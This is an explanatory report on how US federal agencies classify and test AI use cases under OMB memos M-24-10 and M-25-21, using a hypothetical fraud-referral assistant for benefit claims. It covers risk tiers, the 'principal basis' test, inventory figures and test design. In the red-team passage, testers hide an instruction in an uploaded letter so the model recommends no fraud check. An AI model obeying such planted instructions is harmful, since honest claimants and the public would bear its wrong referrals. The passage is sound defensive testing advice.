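# How US federal agencies test whether an AI use case is fit for purpose: risk tiers, red teams and public feedback

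## What agencies must decide and the rules they follow

An official must decide whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system may be used for a particular task and group of people before a United States federal agency lets it influence who receives a benefit, whom the police investigate, what care a patient gets or who gets a government job. Each decision covers one use case, which is one AI system used for one purpose in one agency. An agency that uses the same language model to draft press releases in one office and screen loan applications in another has two use cases and must make two decisions. The rules come mainly from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies. The current text is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21.

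A hypothetical benefits agency handles 50,000 claims a year. A claims officer now reads each file and decides whether to send it to investigators for a fraud check. The agency wants to give its officers an assistant built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The assistant would summarize each file and recommend whether to refer it to investigators, but the officer would still decide. A wrong recommendation could leave an honest claimant waiting weeks for money while investigators look for a fraud that never happened, or it could let a false claim through. The summary could also omit important evidence, such as a doctor's letter that explains an odd gap in someone's work history.

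The assistant is fit for purpose if it is good enough at a stated task, for stated people, by a stated measure, compared with how the agency does the task now. A vendor's promise of "95 percent accuracy" is not enough to judge this without knowing whether it refers to summarising or spotting fraud, whose claims were used, and how accurate the officers are. The agency could test whether, on a sample of last year's claims, the assistant recommends a fraud check for no larger a share of honest claimants than officers do today, and misses no more of the fraud that investigators later confirmed. Both results would have to hold for people who file on paper or through an interpreter as well as for those who file online. If nearly all claims are honest, each extra percentage point of honest claimants wrongly flagged puts about 500 more people a year through a fraud check.

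Reliability here means how often the system gives a correct and consistent result under the conditions where people will use it. Consistency needs a separate check because a language model can give different recommendations when an officer submits the same file twice.

Bias has two meanings in federal documents. In civil rights and testing work, it means that a system makes worse errors about one group than another, or produces worse outcomes for it. For example, a system might flag honest claimants with foreign-sounding names for fraud checks twice as often as other honest claimants. The other meaning is a political slant in a model's answers, which OMB's December memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), addresses. Government Executive (2025) reported that OMB wants language models to put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry,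 and objectivity" first and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. A model could pass a test for political slant and still make worse errors about one group than another.

A red team is a group of people who deliberately try to make a system fail, so that the agency finds the faults before anyone else does. To test the claims assistant, a red team might hide an instruction to recommend no fraud check in an uploaded letter, then see whether the model's recommendation changes.

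### From executive order to memo

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has counted five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents with requirements for federal AI. A few of these contain the rules on testing.

The sequence starts with *Executive Order 13960*, which President Trump signed in December 2020. It lists nine principles for agencies outside defense and intelligence. One requires agencies to use AI consistently with the use cases it was trained for, and to ensure that the use is "accurate, reliable, and effective". Another calls for regular testing and a way to switch off applications that don't work as intended. The training clause fits older systems better than the claims assistant, because nobody trained a general-purpose language model to sort benefit claims. An agency can learn little from what the model was built for,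 so it has to test how well the model sorts claims.

The *AI in Government Act of 2020* gave OMB 270 days to send every agency head a memo on acquiring and using AI. The *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) required OMB to consider the executive order's principles when writing that guidance. The order already required agencies to list their AI use cases each year, and the 2022 act made this a statutory duty for five years, including public versions of the lists.

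OMB issued its first memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), in March 2024, about two and a half years late. It sorted the riskier uses into two overlapping tiers, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting". Agencies had to follow nine minimum practices for uses in either tier, and six more for rights-impacting uses.

After taking office in January 2025, President Trump ordered a revision of M-24-10, and on 3 April 2025 OMB rescinded it and issued M-25-21 in its place. Much of the earlier policy remains. Agencies still have Chief AI Officers, governance boards and public inventories, and they must still test, monitor, train staff, arrange an independent review and hear appeals. OMB also kept its instruction that agencies unable to see a vendor's code or data should query the service and examine the outputs, or give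 the vendor test data and obtain the results. In *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, Brookings emphasized what stayed the same. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found similar elements in a more flexible model that leaves more to each agency.

Under OMB's M-24-10, an agency had to tell people when its use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as the denial of a benefit. It also had to check whether the system performed markedly worse for some demographic groups, and it could not use the AI if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. M-25-21, which replaced it, has no matching duty to notify, and its language on discrimination is more general. It also merges the two tiers into one, "high-impact AI". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's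 new AI use procurement standards* that this would probably be "significantly easier" for agencies, which now have a single determination to make.

OMB wrote the 2024 memo mainly to manage risks to the public's rights and safety, though it also sought to promote innovation. In the 2025 memo, OMB directs agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI" while keeping safeguards. The White House (2025) presented the revision as carrying out an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. A fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, recast Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates". OMB had also asked them to promote AI in the 2024 memo, so the change is one of emphasis. But the officer who checks whether the claims assistant followed the rules now has a stronger instruction to get it into use.

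M-25-21 was still the governing policy in late August 2026, with no sign of an amendment, but other documents have added to it. That month, FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported on new advice from the government's personnel office about how to apply the policy to hiring. OMB's M-26-04 gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to add the rules on political slant to their policies for buying language models and to give staff a way to report answers that break those rules. That memo lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. More changes may follow. GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026) calls for OMB to act, and the House-passed version of the AI in Government Act, as published by the U.S. Congress, would have OMB update its memo within two years.

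### The seven minimum practices

M-25-21 reserves its strictest demands for high-impact AI, which means, roughly, AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Fraud detection in government services is on OMB's list of uses that it presumes to be high-impact, so the claims agency should plan on meeting all seven of the practices that OMB sets out:

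1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects the results expected in real use, and plan how to reduce the risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment, the written record of what the system is for and what it may do to people, before deployment, and keep it current.
3. Monitor the system once it is running, for declining performance, security problems and harm to people's rights.
4. Train the people who operate it to interpret its output and act on it, and repeat the training periodically.
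5. Keep humans in oversight and accountable, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people affected by an AI-enabled decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate, and use the comments in decisions about the system.

OMB sets no minimum accuracy, no sample size and no limit on how many claimants can be wrongly flagged, and it tells agencies to keep their effort proportionate to the risk. Two agencies could therefore comply in full while one tests much more rigorously than the other.

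OMB also does not name red-teaming as a duty in M-25-21. It requires "pre-deployment testing", and a red team is one way to meet part of that requirement. In the earlier M-24-10, OMB encouraged agencies buying generative AI, which produces text or images, to ask for red-team results in their contracts. The argument for using a red team under M-25-21 is that OMB's description of risk includes people deliberately manipulating an AI system into misclassifying something. Fraudsters have a strong incentive to try that on the claims assistant, and a test on ordinary past claims would probably not catch it.

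Agencies can consult the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for testing methods. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and cautions that the actions under them are not a checklist. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* lists "valid and reliable" among the traits of a trustworthy system. OMB pointed agencies to the framework in M-24-10 but not in M-25-21, so agencies can use it to organise their testing but not to replace any of the seven practices.

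### Who does what

M-25-21 spreads the work across several people but does not specify who must draft the test plan or the impact assessment. In the claims agency, the natural choice is the program office, which runs the benefit and wants the assistant.

| Who | Part in the decision |
|---|---|
| Program office | Proposes the use case, states the task and the measure, arranges the tests and drafts the impact assessment |
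| Chief AI Officer | Sets up the process for identifying high-impact uses, tracks them, oversees compliance and maintains the inventory; alone may waive a minimum practice |
| AI governance board | Coordinates AI policy across a large agency; the deputy secretary or an equivalent chairs it, and members include legal, privacy, security and civil rights staff |
| Independent reviewer | Works in the agency but took no part in developing the system; looks for gaps and concerns in the impact assessment |
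| Official who accepts the risk | Receives the reviewer's comments and signs the assessment |

OMB wants that last signature to come from the "lowest appropriate level", preferably from someone accountable for the program's results. For the claims assistant, this might be the head of the claims division. This makes sense because that person knows how fraud checks can go wrong and will have to deal with the complaints. But the head of claims may also have a backlog to clear and strongly want the assistant running. The independent reviewer is the main check inside the process, but a weak one. The agency must put the reviewer's comments into the assessment and show them to the signing official, but M-25-21 doesn't give the reviewer a veto. M-24-10 was somewhat firmer. It gave the review to the Chief AI Officer, an oversight board or another office with testing duties, and required that reviewer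 to make sure that the system worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

Signing the assessment does not replace the security approval that any federal information system needs. The claims assistant has to clear both.

### What lies outside the rules

M-25-21 does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system. Other policies govern those systems, and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a June 2026 presidential directive called for deeper partnerships with AI companies. OMB encourages intelligence agencies to follow the seven practices but does not require them to in any of their work. M-25-21 applies to the Defense Department's AI outside national security systems, but the department does not have to publish an inventory of individual use cases, so outsiders have less to check.

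Basic and applied research is also exempt, unless its purpose is to develop a particular application for an agency. The memo would therefore cover a team adapting a language model for the claims office, but not a laboratory studying how such models read medical letters. The memo also excludes software that follows only rules written by people. If the benefits agency used a fixed formula to flag every claim with two home addresses, it would not have to follow any of the seven practices, even if the formula sent the same honest claimants to investigators as an AI system would.

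The agency would have to follow these rules even if it bought the assistant off the shelf. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) spared agencies from reporting every commercial product separately, but any high-impact use still needed its own entry. OMB states that the memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant whom the assistant wrongly flags would have to rely on the agency's appeals process or on other law.

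## Sorting use cases by risk

The claims agency has to classify its assistant before planning any tests, because the classification determines whether M-25-21 requires all seven minimum practices or none.

### The definition and the list

OMB defines high-impact AI by how much a decision depends on the AI's output and by what the decision affects. The output must be "a principal basis" for a decision or action. That decision or action must also have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on at least one of these:

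1. civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
2. access to programs such as education, housing, insurance, credit and jobs
3. access to critical services or resources that the government provides
4. people's health and safety
5. public safety or critical infrastructure
6. strategic assets, such as high-value property and information that the government has marked sensitive or classified

For the claims assistant, the effect half of the test is easier to settle. Sending a claim to investigators doesn't deny it, but can hold up a claimant's rent money for weeks, which is a material effect on access to a government benefit. That is enough, because OMB put "or" between its four adjectives, so an effect doesn't have to be legally binding to count.

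OMB also lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Five concern physical danger: safety systems in infrastructure and buildings, moving machines, weapons, hazardous substances, and the design of structures that could fail. Three cover law enforcement, risk assessments of foreign nationals, and biometric identification of people in public places. One covers access to government facilities, and another covers sanctions and trade controls. Health care, limits on protected speech, federal employment, and official translation each have their own category. The last covers federal benefits and services, including the "detection of fraudulent use or attempted use of government services", which is what the claims assistant is for.

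A use can be high-impact without appearing on the list, as long as it meets the definition. This matters more than it did in 2024, because the list now omits some uses. OMB's M-24-10 also listed election systems, emotion detection, the monitoring of students, and recommendations about child custody, none of which has its own category in M-25-21. An agency's use of AI to advise on custody would now be high-impact only if it met the definition, with no presumption that it does.

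### What counts as a principal basis

OMB doesn't define "principal basis" in either memo. The phrase most naturally means that the decision rests mainly on the AI's output, but OMB wrote "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", which leaves room for more than one. If an officer refers a claim because the assistant recommended it and because an employer phoned to say that the claimant was still at work, both reasons could be principal bases for the referral.

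In a footnote to M-25-21, OMB notes that AI can be used in a listed activity without being a principal basis for a decision or action. For example, software that puts the pages of a claim in date order helps with fraud detection, but officers don't refer claimants because of the page order. OMB therefore tells agencies to consider the specific output and its risks, not only the name of the program.

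OMB states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. The claims agency therefore can't take a use out of the high-impact tier just by writing that "an officer makes the final decision". An officer who approves 200 recommendations a day may add very little. In its 2024 memo, OMB called this danger automation bias, the tendency to favor an automated suggestion too much and overlook evidence against it.

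If the agency believes that a listed use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact, an "appropriate agency official" must document that conclusion and notify the Chief AI Officer. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination with its justification. OMB doesn't require a minimum amount of evidence or the Chief AI Officer's approval, but the officer can reopen any determination at any time and decide that the use is high-impact.

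OMB presumes that AI in the fifteen categories is high-impact if it "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Read literally, the presumption applies only once an official has found that the AI is a principal basis, so an official who finds that it isn't would have no presumption to rebut and no determination to write. OMB can't have intended this, because it requires a written determination for uses in these categories that don't meet the definition of high-impact, and the most obvious reason not to meet it is that the AI isn't a principal basis. An agency should write the determination whenever the task itself is on the list.

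### The claims assistant under both memos

The biggest changes in 2025 were to when a presumption arose and how much work was needed to rebut it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes the 2025 change as a move from AI that agencies used to "control or significantly influence" outcomes to AI that is the principal basis for them. This description is accurate for the lists of presumed uses, but the 2024 definitions already contained the words "principal basis".

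| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Core definition | Output is a principal basis for a decision affecting rights or safety (for safety, AI that acts directly also counts) | Output is a principal basis for a decision with one of six kinds of effect |
| When a listed use is presumed risky | Output controls or significantly influences the outcome | Output serves as a principal basis |
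| Who can rebut the presumption | The Chief AI Officer alone | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer |
| What the rebuttal needs | A documented risk assessment of that system in its context | Written documentation |
| When OMB sees it | Within 30 days | On request |

Under the 2024 memo, the claims assistant would almost certainly have started in the tier. The memo listed fraud detection, and a recommendation that an officer sees before deciding is likely to influence the decision significantly. The Chief AI Officer could still have removed the assistant, but only personally and after a risk assessment showed that its output was not a principal basis for referrals.

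Under the 2025 memo, an official could in good faith classify the assistant as high-impact or not. If officers read the assistant's summary instead of the file, its output is clearly a principal basis for their decisions, and the assistant is high-impact. They might sometimes disagree with its recommendation, but the facts they use to disagree also come from the assistant. If the summary omits the doctor's letter that explains a gap in someone's work history, the officer never weighs it.

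Now suppose the assistant links each point in its summary to a page in the file. Officers check those pages, look for contrary evidence and write their own reasons for every referral. Auditors regularly find that officers reject the recommendation when the file doesn't support it. The agency could reasonably say that the referral is based on the file and the officer's judgment, and that the assistant only helped the officer find information.

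Both versions use the same software but differ in how officers work, so the person who classifies the assistant has to know what officers will actually do.

The agency's own budget papers may help check whether officers will still study every file. If an officer now spends 30 minutes on each file, 50,000 claims take 25,000 hours a year. If the program office justifies the purchase by promising to cut the time to six minutes per file, it expects to save 20,000 hours. It can't easily promise that saving and also say that officers will study every file. An assistant that points to the right pages could make a full review somewhat quicker, but probably not five times quicker.

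The agency could also change what the assistant does. The agency would have a stronger case for keeping the assistant out of the tier if the assistant only extracted dates and amounts than if it recommended a fraud check. But the agency would have to remove the recommendation from the software, not just from its description.

### How agencies sorted their systems in 2025

Agencies reported 3,611 use cases for 2025 and classed 445 of them, or 12.3 percent, as high-impact. In the 2024 inventory, they flagged 351 as affecting rights or safety, a smaller number but a larger share (16.5 percent, according to Brookings).

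Other published figures for 2024 are lower because OMB released more than one version of that inventory. The first was current as of 16 December 2024, according to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). Martorana (2025), in *AI in Action*, wrote that it covered 37 agencies and more than 1,700 uses, about 13 percent of which could affect rights or safety. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1,700* counted 227 such uses. More agencies then reported, and by 23 January 2025 OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) covered 41 agencies and 2,133 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* compared the 2025 total with the older figure of 1,757, so it found growth of 105 percent, while Brookings found 69 percent.

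| Inventory | Use cases | Flagged as higher-risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, December version | 1,757 | 227 | 12.9% |
| 2024, January version | 2,133 | 351 | 16.5% |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 445 | 12.3% |

Whether the share fell much depends on the baseline. The January version is the better one because it is more complete, but part of the drop comes from a change in NASA's reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mainly by adding research projects it had previously left out, and classed only one as high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be 13.9 percent.

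Another 110 uses carry a label, new in 2025, for uses that an agency presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not. If agencies had left all of these in the high-impact tier, the tier's share would have been 15.4 percent. Some of the 110 probably belong outside it, as the page-sorting example suggests, but outsiders can rarely tell which.

Tracking individual systems is more informative than comparing totals. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name across the two years. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, most (175) kept a high-impact label after the memo changed, while 32 lost it. Eight other uses gained one. The 32 included nine Justice Department systems for law enforcement, among them machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis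 for a decision. However, the matching covered only 207 of the 351 uses flagged in 2024, and it would have missed any system whose name had changed.

The label is also spread very unevenly across agencies. Veterans Affairs has 215 of the 445 high-impact uses. These make up 59 percent of its inventory, compared with about 7 percent for the rest of the government. Health and Human Services (HHS) classes two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact, and FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* found that neither was yet in full use. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions about how it had reached these results.

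A hospital system and a research funder do different things with AI, so a department's mission explains some of this, but not all of it. One of the high-impact entries that Government Executive found at Veterans Affairs summarizes clinical data. At HHS, an AI system built with the data company Palantir extracts details about parents from notices on children separated from their families at the border. HHS classified that system as safety-impacting in 2024 but removed it from that tier in 2025 because it was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and its output was not a principal basis for decisions.

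HHS has a reasonable point about extraction. FedScoop noted that staff had previously tracked this information "manually and inconsistently", and the tool is meant to show them what is missing. But an extraction error could still leave a child's file with the wrong information about a parent. How serious that is depends on whether anyone checks the original notice. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the margin for error in such work is "extremely low", and complained that the public gets only a two-sentence justification.

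Two other HHS entries are harder to defend. One is for a planned system that would read scholarship essays from future nurses and other health workers and "do the first cut at scoring". HHS flagged it in 2024, but in 2025 did not even list it as presumed high-impact. A low first score could plausibly cost an applicant a scholarship, and OMB's definition of high-impact includes access to education. The other entry's description changed along with its label. In 2024, HHS described a tool that would sort reports about the safety of children released from its care and recommend which to handle first. A very similar 2025 entry covers extracting data from the reports and checking that they are complete, but doesn't mention priorities. The new label may be right if HHS removed the ranking, but the inventory doesn't show whether it did.

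Offices within the same department also apply the high-impact label differently. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the label from uses when the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, which is also part of Homeland Security, kept the label on uses whose output was not the "sole basis". Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and only one of them called it high-impact. Several agencies removed some of their high-impact labels around the April 2026 compliance deadline.

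### Does an official's review supply the basis?

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has given the fullest argument for keeping AI assistants out of the tier. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, its director, Kupor (2026), argues that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the AI-assisted work. Kupor reasons that these steps "supply the decision's own justification", and does not claim that having a human present is enough.

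The official should be able to reach the same result from the source documents. Starr's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* gives the example of checking whether an applicant meets a job's minimum qualifications. The job requirements and the résumé determine the answer. AI that highlights the relevant lines of the résumé helps the official find that answer, but it is not the basis for the decision if the official considers the whole application.

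There are good arguments for this. OMB chose the words "principal basis" rather than "any influence", and its footnote allows for AI that helps with a sensitive decision without being the main basis for it. If any influence were enough, an agency might need an impact assessment and an independent review for a search tool that finds a date in a résumé. The few people who know how to test AI would then have less time for systems that score people.

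Caution also has drawbacks. Starr, OPM's chief information officer, writes that federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. An employee who tries a new tool risks being accused of misusing AI, while other people benefit from the faster hiring. Many employees therefore do nothing, and some applicants take other jobs while they wait.

Kupor also requires agencies to apply a "functional, not formal" test, which means identifying what really justifies the decision in the documented workflow. The official must have access to the documents behind each AI output, and the agency must check a sample of outputs for accuracy, paying particular attention to results that would remove an applicant. A use becomes high-impact if officials in practice approve AI outputs without reviewing the record, if an official's written reasons merely repeat the AI's, or if nobody can trace a score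 back to the applicant's answers. An agency should revisit its determination if an audit shows that the reviews aren't working as described.

Anex-Ries told FedScoop that the memo was generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions, but worried that "a tool can have a really significant impact on an outcome" and still not be labeled high-impact. The most striking example, for Anex-Ries, is AI that assesses job candidates, summarizes their applications and makes recommendations about them. Such a tool would probably strongly influence who gets hired, yet OPM considers it generally not high-impact when officials review the applications themselves. Anex-Ries also pointed out that the label only requires safeguards and doesn't ban the tool, which Kupor's memo also acknowledges.

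Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, objects to OMB's test itself, which she told FedScoop is "extremely narrow as a definition". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, doubts that officials can apply it. High-impact systems usually combine software with a human process, so it "can be really hard to tell", she says, whether the software is a principal basis for a decision. Friedler would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to answer.

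Friedler's question would produce more consistent labels, but it would also add the software that sorts pages to the tier. The tier would become much larger, and OMB would probably have to relax the practices for its lower-risk use cases.

The deeper disagreement is about what makes a decision "rest" on something. Kupor looks at what justifies a decision, and Anex-Ries at what influences it. The claims assistant can influence a decision without being part of its justification. Imagine two claims with the same unexplained gap in work history. The assistant flags one, and an officer reads it closely, finds the gap and writes a sound reason for a fraud check. The assistant doesn't flag the other, and the officer passes it after a quick look. The file justifies the referral, but the assistant's flag is the reason that one claimant faces investigators and the other doesn't. An audit of the referred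 claims alone would find nothing wrong. In this case, the influence test is the better guide to who needs protection, even if OPM's reading fits the words of the memo.

OPM's approach also depends on evidence that an agency may never collect. The agency can find out whether officers really review files independently only by monitoring what they do, and M-25-21 requires that kind of monitoring only for high-impact uses. Kupor's memo partly addresses this problem by calling for sampling, but it is advisory, covers only hiring, and is overridden by M-25-21 wherever the two conflict. The claims agency can apply the memo's reasoning, but it should then use sampling too.

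### A second opinion from an inspector general

A month after Kupor's memo, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) took a stricter view of a use much like the claims assistant. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported on an advisory about a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. SBA had not listed the pilot in its inventory. Its managers said that the pilot was not high-impact, although the model might mark loans as fraudulent. The inspector general believed that the pilot was high-impact.

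FedScoop reported that SBA signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January for a fraud prevention pilot and expanded the work in July. SBA (2026) wrote in its announcement of the expansion that Palantir's software would help it analyze large datasets, flag anomalies and find possible signs of coordinated schemes.

Fraud detection is on OMB's list by name, so the managers at least owed a written determination explaining why this use fell outside the definition. They could have made an argument like OPM's, that a flag doesn't prove fraud and an investigator would still have to find the evidence. Calling the system a pilot doesn't remove the need for a determination. M-25-21 can exempt a small, short pilot from the minimum practices, but only if the Chief AI Officer certifies it, and the exemption doesn't change what the system does to borrowers. The inspector general also found that SBA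 had no process for identifying high-impact uses. SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to create a better process for this.

Neither the advisory nor OPM's memo binds other agencies. An official classifying a fraud tool can cite a federal office to support either position. The inspector general's view fits the claims agency better because it concerns fraud detection rather than hiring.

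### Two levels or four

Some of this conflict comes from having only two levels. An agency that moves a use just below the high-impact line goes from seven duties to none, which gives a program office with a backlog a strong reason to argue about the line. OMB softens this a little by letting agencies match their effort to the risk within the high-impact tier, but it offers no lighter set of duties for uses just below it.

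OMB rejected a graded scheme in 2024. Some commenters on the draft of M-24-10 had proposed levels such as high, limited and low risk, similar to those in the European Union's AI Act. In *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB replied that its own method was "more streamlined" because it identifies the uses that pass a single threshold of high risk. OMB also refused to write a closed list of risky uses, because the technology keeps changing and the risk of any use depends heavily on its context.

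Canada's federal government sorts systems into four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact. Departments fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score determines the system's level. Higher levels require more safeguards, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. The scheme covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it.

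In Canada, a system's risk level helps decide how much human involvement it needs, whereas a US agency can cite human involvement as a reason why a system doesn't belong in the risky tier. The Canadian scheme would cover the claims assistant whatever officers did with its advice, and the argument would be about its risk level.

Grading also has drawbacks. Four levels create three boundaries to argue over, officials who score their own system can skew their answers, and scoring hundreds of harmless tools would take staff time. More levels would help the American system only if the new ones were below the current threshold. A middle level for AI that significantly influences a listed decision, with a duty to test and monitor it, would cover both versions of the claims assistant. It would also make the "principal basis" question less important, because the answer would no longer decide between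 seven duties and none.

Under the current rules, sorting the assistant too low is a much more serious mistake than sorting it too high. If the agency sorts it too high, staff do unnecessary work, perhaps for some months, though the Chief AI Officer may be able to waive a practice that would seriously impede critical operations. If the agency sorts it too low, it may skip all seven practices, starting with the test before launch. If the assistant is a common commercial product, it may not even get its own inventory entry under OMB's 2025 reporting rules.

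The Chief AI Officer could reopen the decision but would need a reason to, and the practices the agency skipped include the monitoring and public comments that might provide one. Honest claimants whom the assistant wrongly flagged could still use the program's ordinary appeals, but M-25-21 would not require anyone to count them or check whether the assistant was the cause.

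## Testing whether a system is reliable enough

Once the claims agency has classed its assistant as high-impact, it must test the assistant and complete an impact assessment before launch. It makes sense to draft the assessment first, because the agency uses it to state what the assistant is supposed to achieve. Without that statement, the agency can measure the assistant's error rate but can't judge whether it is low enough.

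### What goes into the impact assessment

OMB requires seven elements. The right-hand column shows what the claims agency might write under each.

| Element | What the agency must document | Claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and benefit | What the AI is for and the benefit expected, compared with the existing process | Officers decide claims faster, with no more wrong referrals than now |
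| Data and model quality | The data behind the system's design, training, testing and operation, whether it suits the purpose, and what it contains about legally protected groups | The vendor's account of its training data, and a description of the past claims in the test |
| Potential impacts | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, both of using the AI and of not using it, with plans to reduce harm | Late payments to honest claimants if the assistant errs; a growing backlog if nothing changes |
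| Reassessment | A schedule, and procedures for testing again after a significant modification | Every six months, and whenever the vendor changes the model |
| Costs | Direct costs and any expected savings | Licenses, testing and officers' time |
| Independent review | Concerns and gaps found by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system | Comments from a statistician in another office |
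| Risk acceptance | The signature of the person who accepts the risk | The head of the claims division |

The first element matters most for testing, because it makes the agency compare the system with the agency's current way of working. A system can run as designed and still fail that comparison. Veterans Affairs (VA) bought a system called SoKat to read veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), VA retired SoKat in January 2023, before it entered production, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost.

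OMB lets agencies support this element with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so the claims agency could comply by writing a paragraph about faster service, but it would then have nothing to test the system against. A reviewer who finds only vague claims under "purpose and benefit" should send the assessment back.

OMB also tells agencies to keep the assessment current "using target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes". A target variable is what a system tries to predict, or the answer that testers compare its output with. For the claims assistant, whether a claim really warranted a fraud check is closer to what OMB describes than whether an officer referred it last year. Testing against referrals would only measure how well the assistant imitates officers, and an assistant that copied every decision, including the mistakes, would score 100 percent. However, the agency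 already has the referrals on record, and finding out which claims warranted a check takes much more work.

### Turning "fit for purpose" into a pass mark

A claim that a test can prove wrong has five parts. For the assistant's recommendations, they might be:

- **Task:** recommend whether to send a claim for a fraud check.
- **Population:** every claim that the agency received in the past 12 months, whether on paper, online or through an interpreter.
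- **Measure:** the share of recommendations that are wrong, as judged by experts who have read the whole file.
- **Pass mark:** below 8 percent.
- **Baseline:** officers working without the assistant, who get about 8 percent wrong.

The agency has to choose the 8 percent limit itself because OMB sets no figure. On 50,000 claims a year, that limit allows up to 4,000 wrong recommendations. Matching the officers is a reasonable minimum, because claimants would then be no worse off than they are today. The agency could arguably require more of the assistant, because a single model is likely to make the same mistake on every similar file, and one kind of honest claimant could face a fraud check year after year. Forty officers make different mistakes, so a claimant who has bad luck with one may do better with another.

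The agency should set the pass mark before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, a program office that has waited a year for the assistant and sees an error rate of 7 percent will find it easy to justify a limit of 8 percent.

A system can also have a low overall error rate and still be useless. Suppose that only 2 percent of claims warrant a fraud check. A program that never recommended a check would be wrong on just 2 percent of claims and would easily beat the pass mark, but it would catch no fraud. The agency therefore needs at least two pass marks, one for the false positive rate (the share flagged among people who should not be) and one for the share of claims warranting a check that the assistant misses.

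The summaries need a separate measure. Before seeing a summary, an expert can list the facts in the file that bear on the decision, such as the doctor's letter. The expert then checks which of those facts the summary leaves out and whether it states anything the file doesn't support. The second check matters because language models sometimes produce hallucinations, or plausible but false statements. Officials at five of the 12 agencies covered by GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raised hallucinations or biased outputs as a problem.

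### Building the test

The test claims should be a random sample of real ones, with each claim equally likely to be chosen. Vendors tend to demonstrate their products on clean files, and staff who pick examples by hand tend to pick memorable ones. A random sample will include crooked scans, missing pages and answers written in the wrong box, in roughly the proportions that officers see them. It will include very few claims from people trying to fool the assistant, so a red team has to test for that separately.

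Two experienced investigators then read each file and independently decide whether it warranted a fraud check. A third settles any disagreement. None of them should see the assistant's output first, because a confident recommendation can sway a borderline judgment and make the assistant look more accurate than it is. It also helps to record how often the first two investigators disagree, because a pass mark of 2 percent makes little sense if they differ on 10 percent of claims.

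Claims that warrant a check are rare. A random sample of 200 would contain about four, too few to measure how often the assistant misses them. If it missed one, its measured miss rate would be 25 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 70 percent. The agency can add a second sample of, say, 100 claims in which investigators confirmed fraud, and report the result separately.

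The second sample is flawed because it includes only frauds that officers spotted. Officers therefore appear to have a perfect record on it, and frauds that nobody suspected are missing. For a fair baseline, other officers should review these files afresh, mixed in with ordinary claims. To learn anything about unsuspected fraud, the agency would have to fully investigate some randomly chosen claims, which is expensive and subjects honest people to investigation. A few such investigations may still be worthwhile, since no other part of the test can show what both the officers and the assistant miss.

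To check consistency, the agency should run each file several times, with the settings it will use at work. An average error rate of 5 percent on 200 claims could mean that the assistant gets the same 10 claims wrong every time, or that it gets 50 claims wrong one time in five. In the first case, the agency can study the 10 files and perhaps find the cause. In the second, whether a claimant faces investigators depends partly on when an officer runs the assistant. Repeated runs show more about how consistent the assistant is, but five runs on 200 claims still test it on only 200 people's files, not 1,000.

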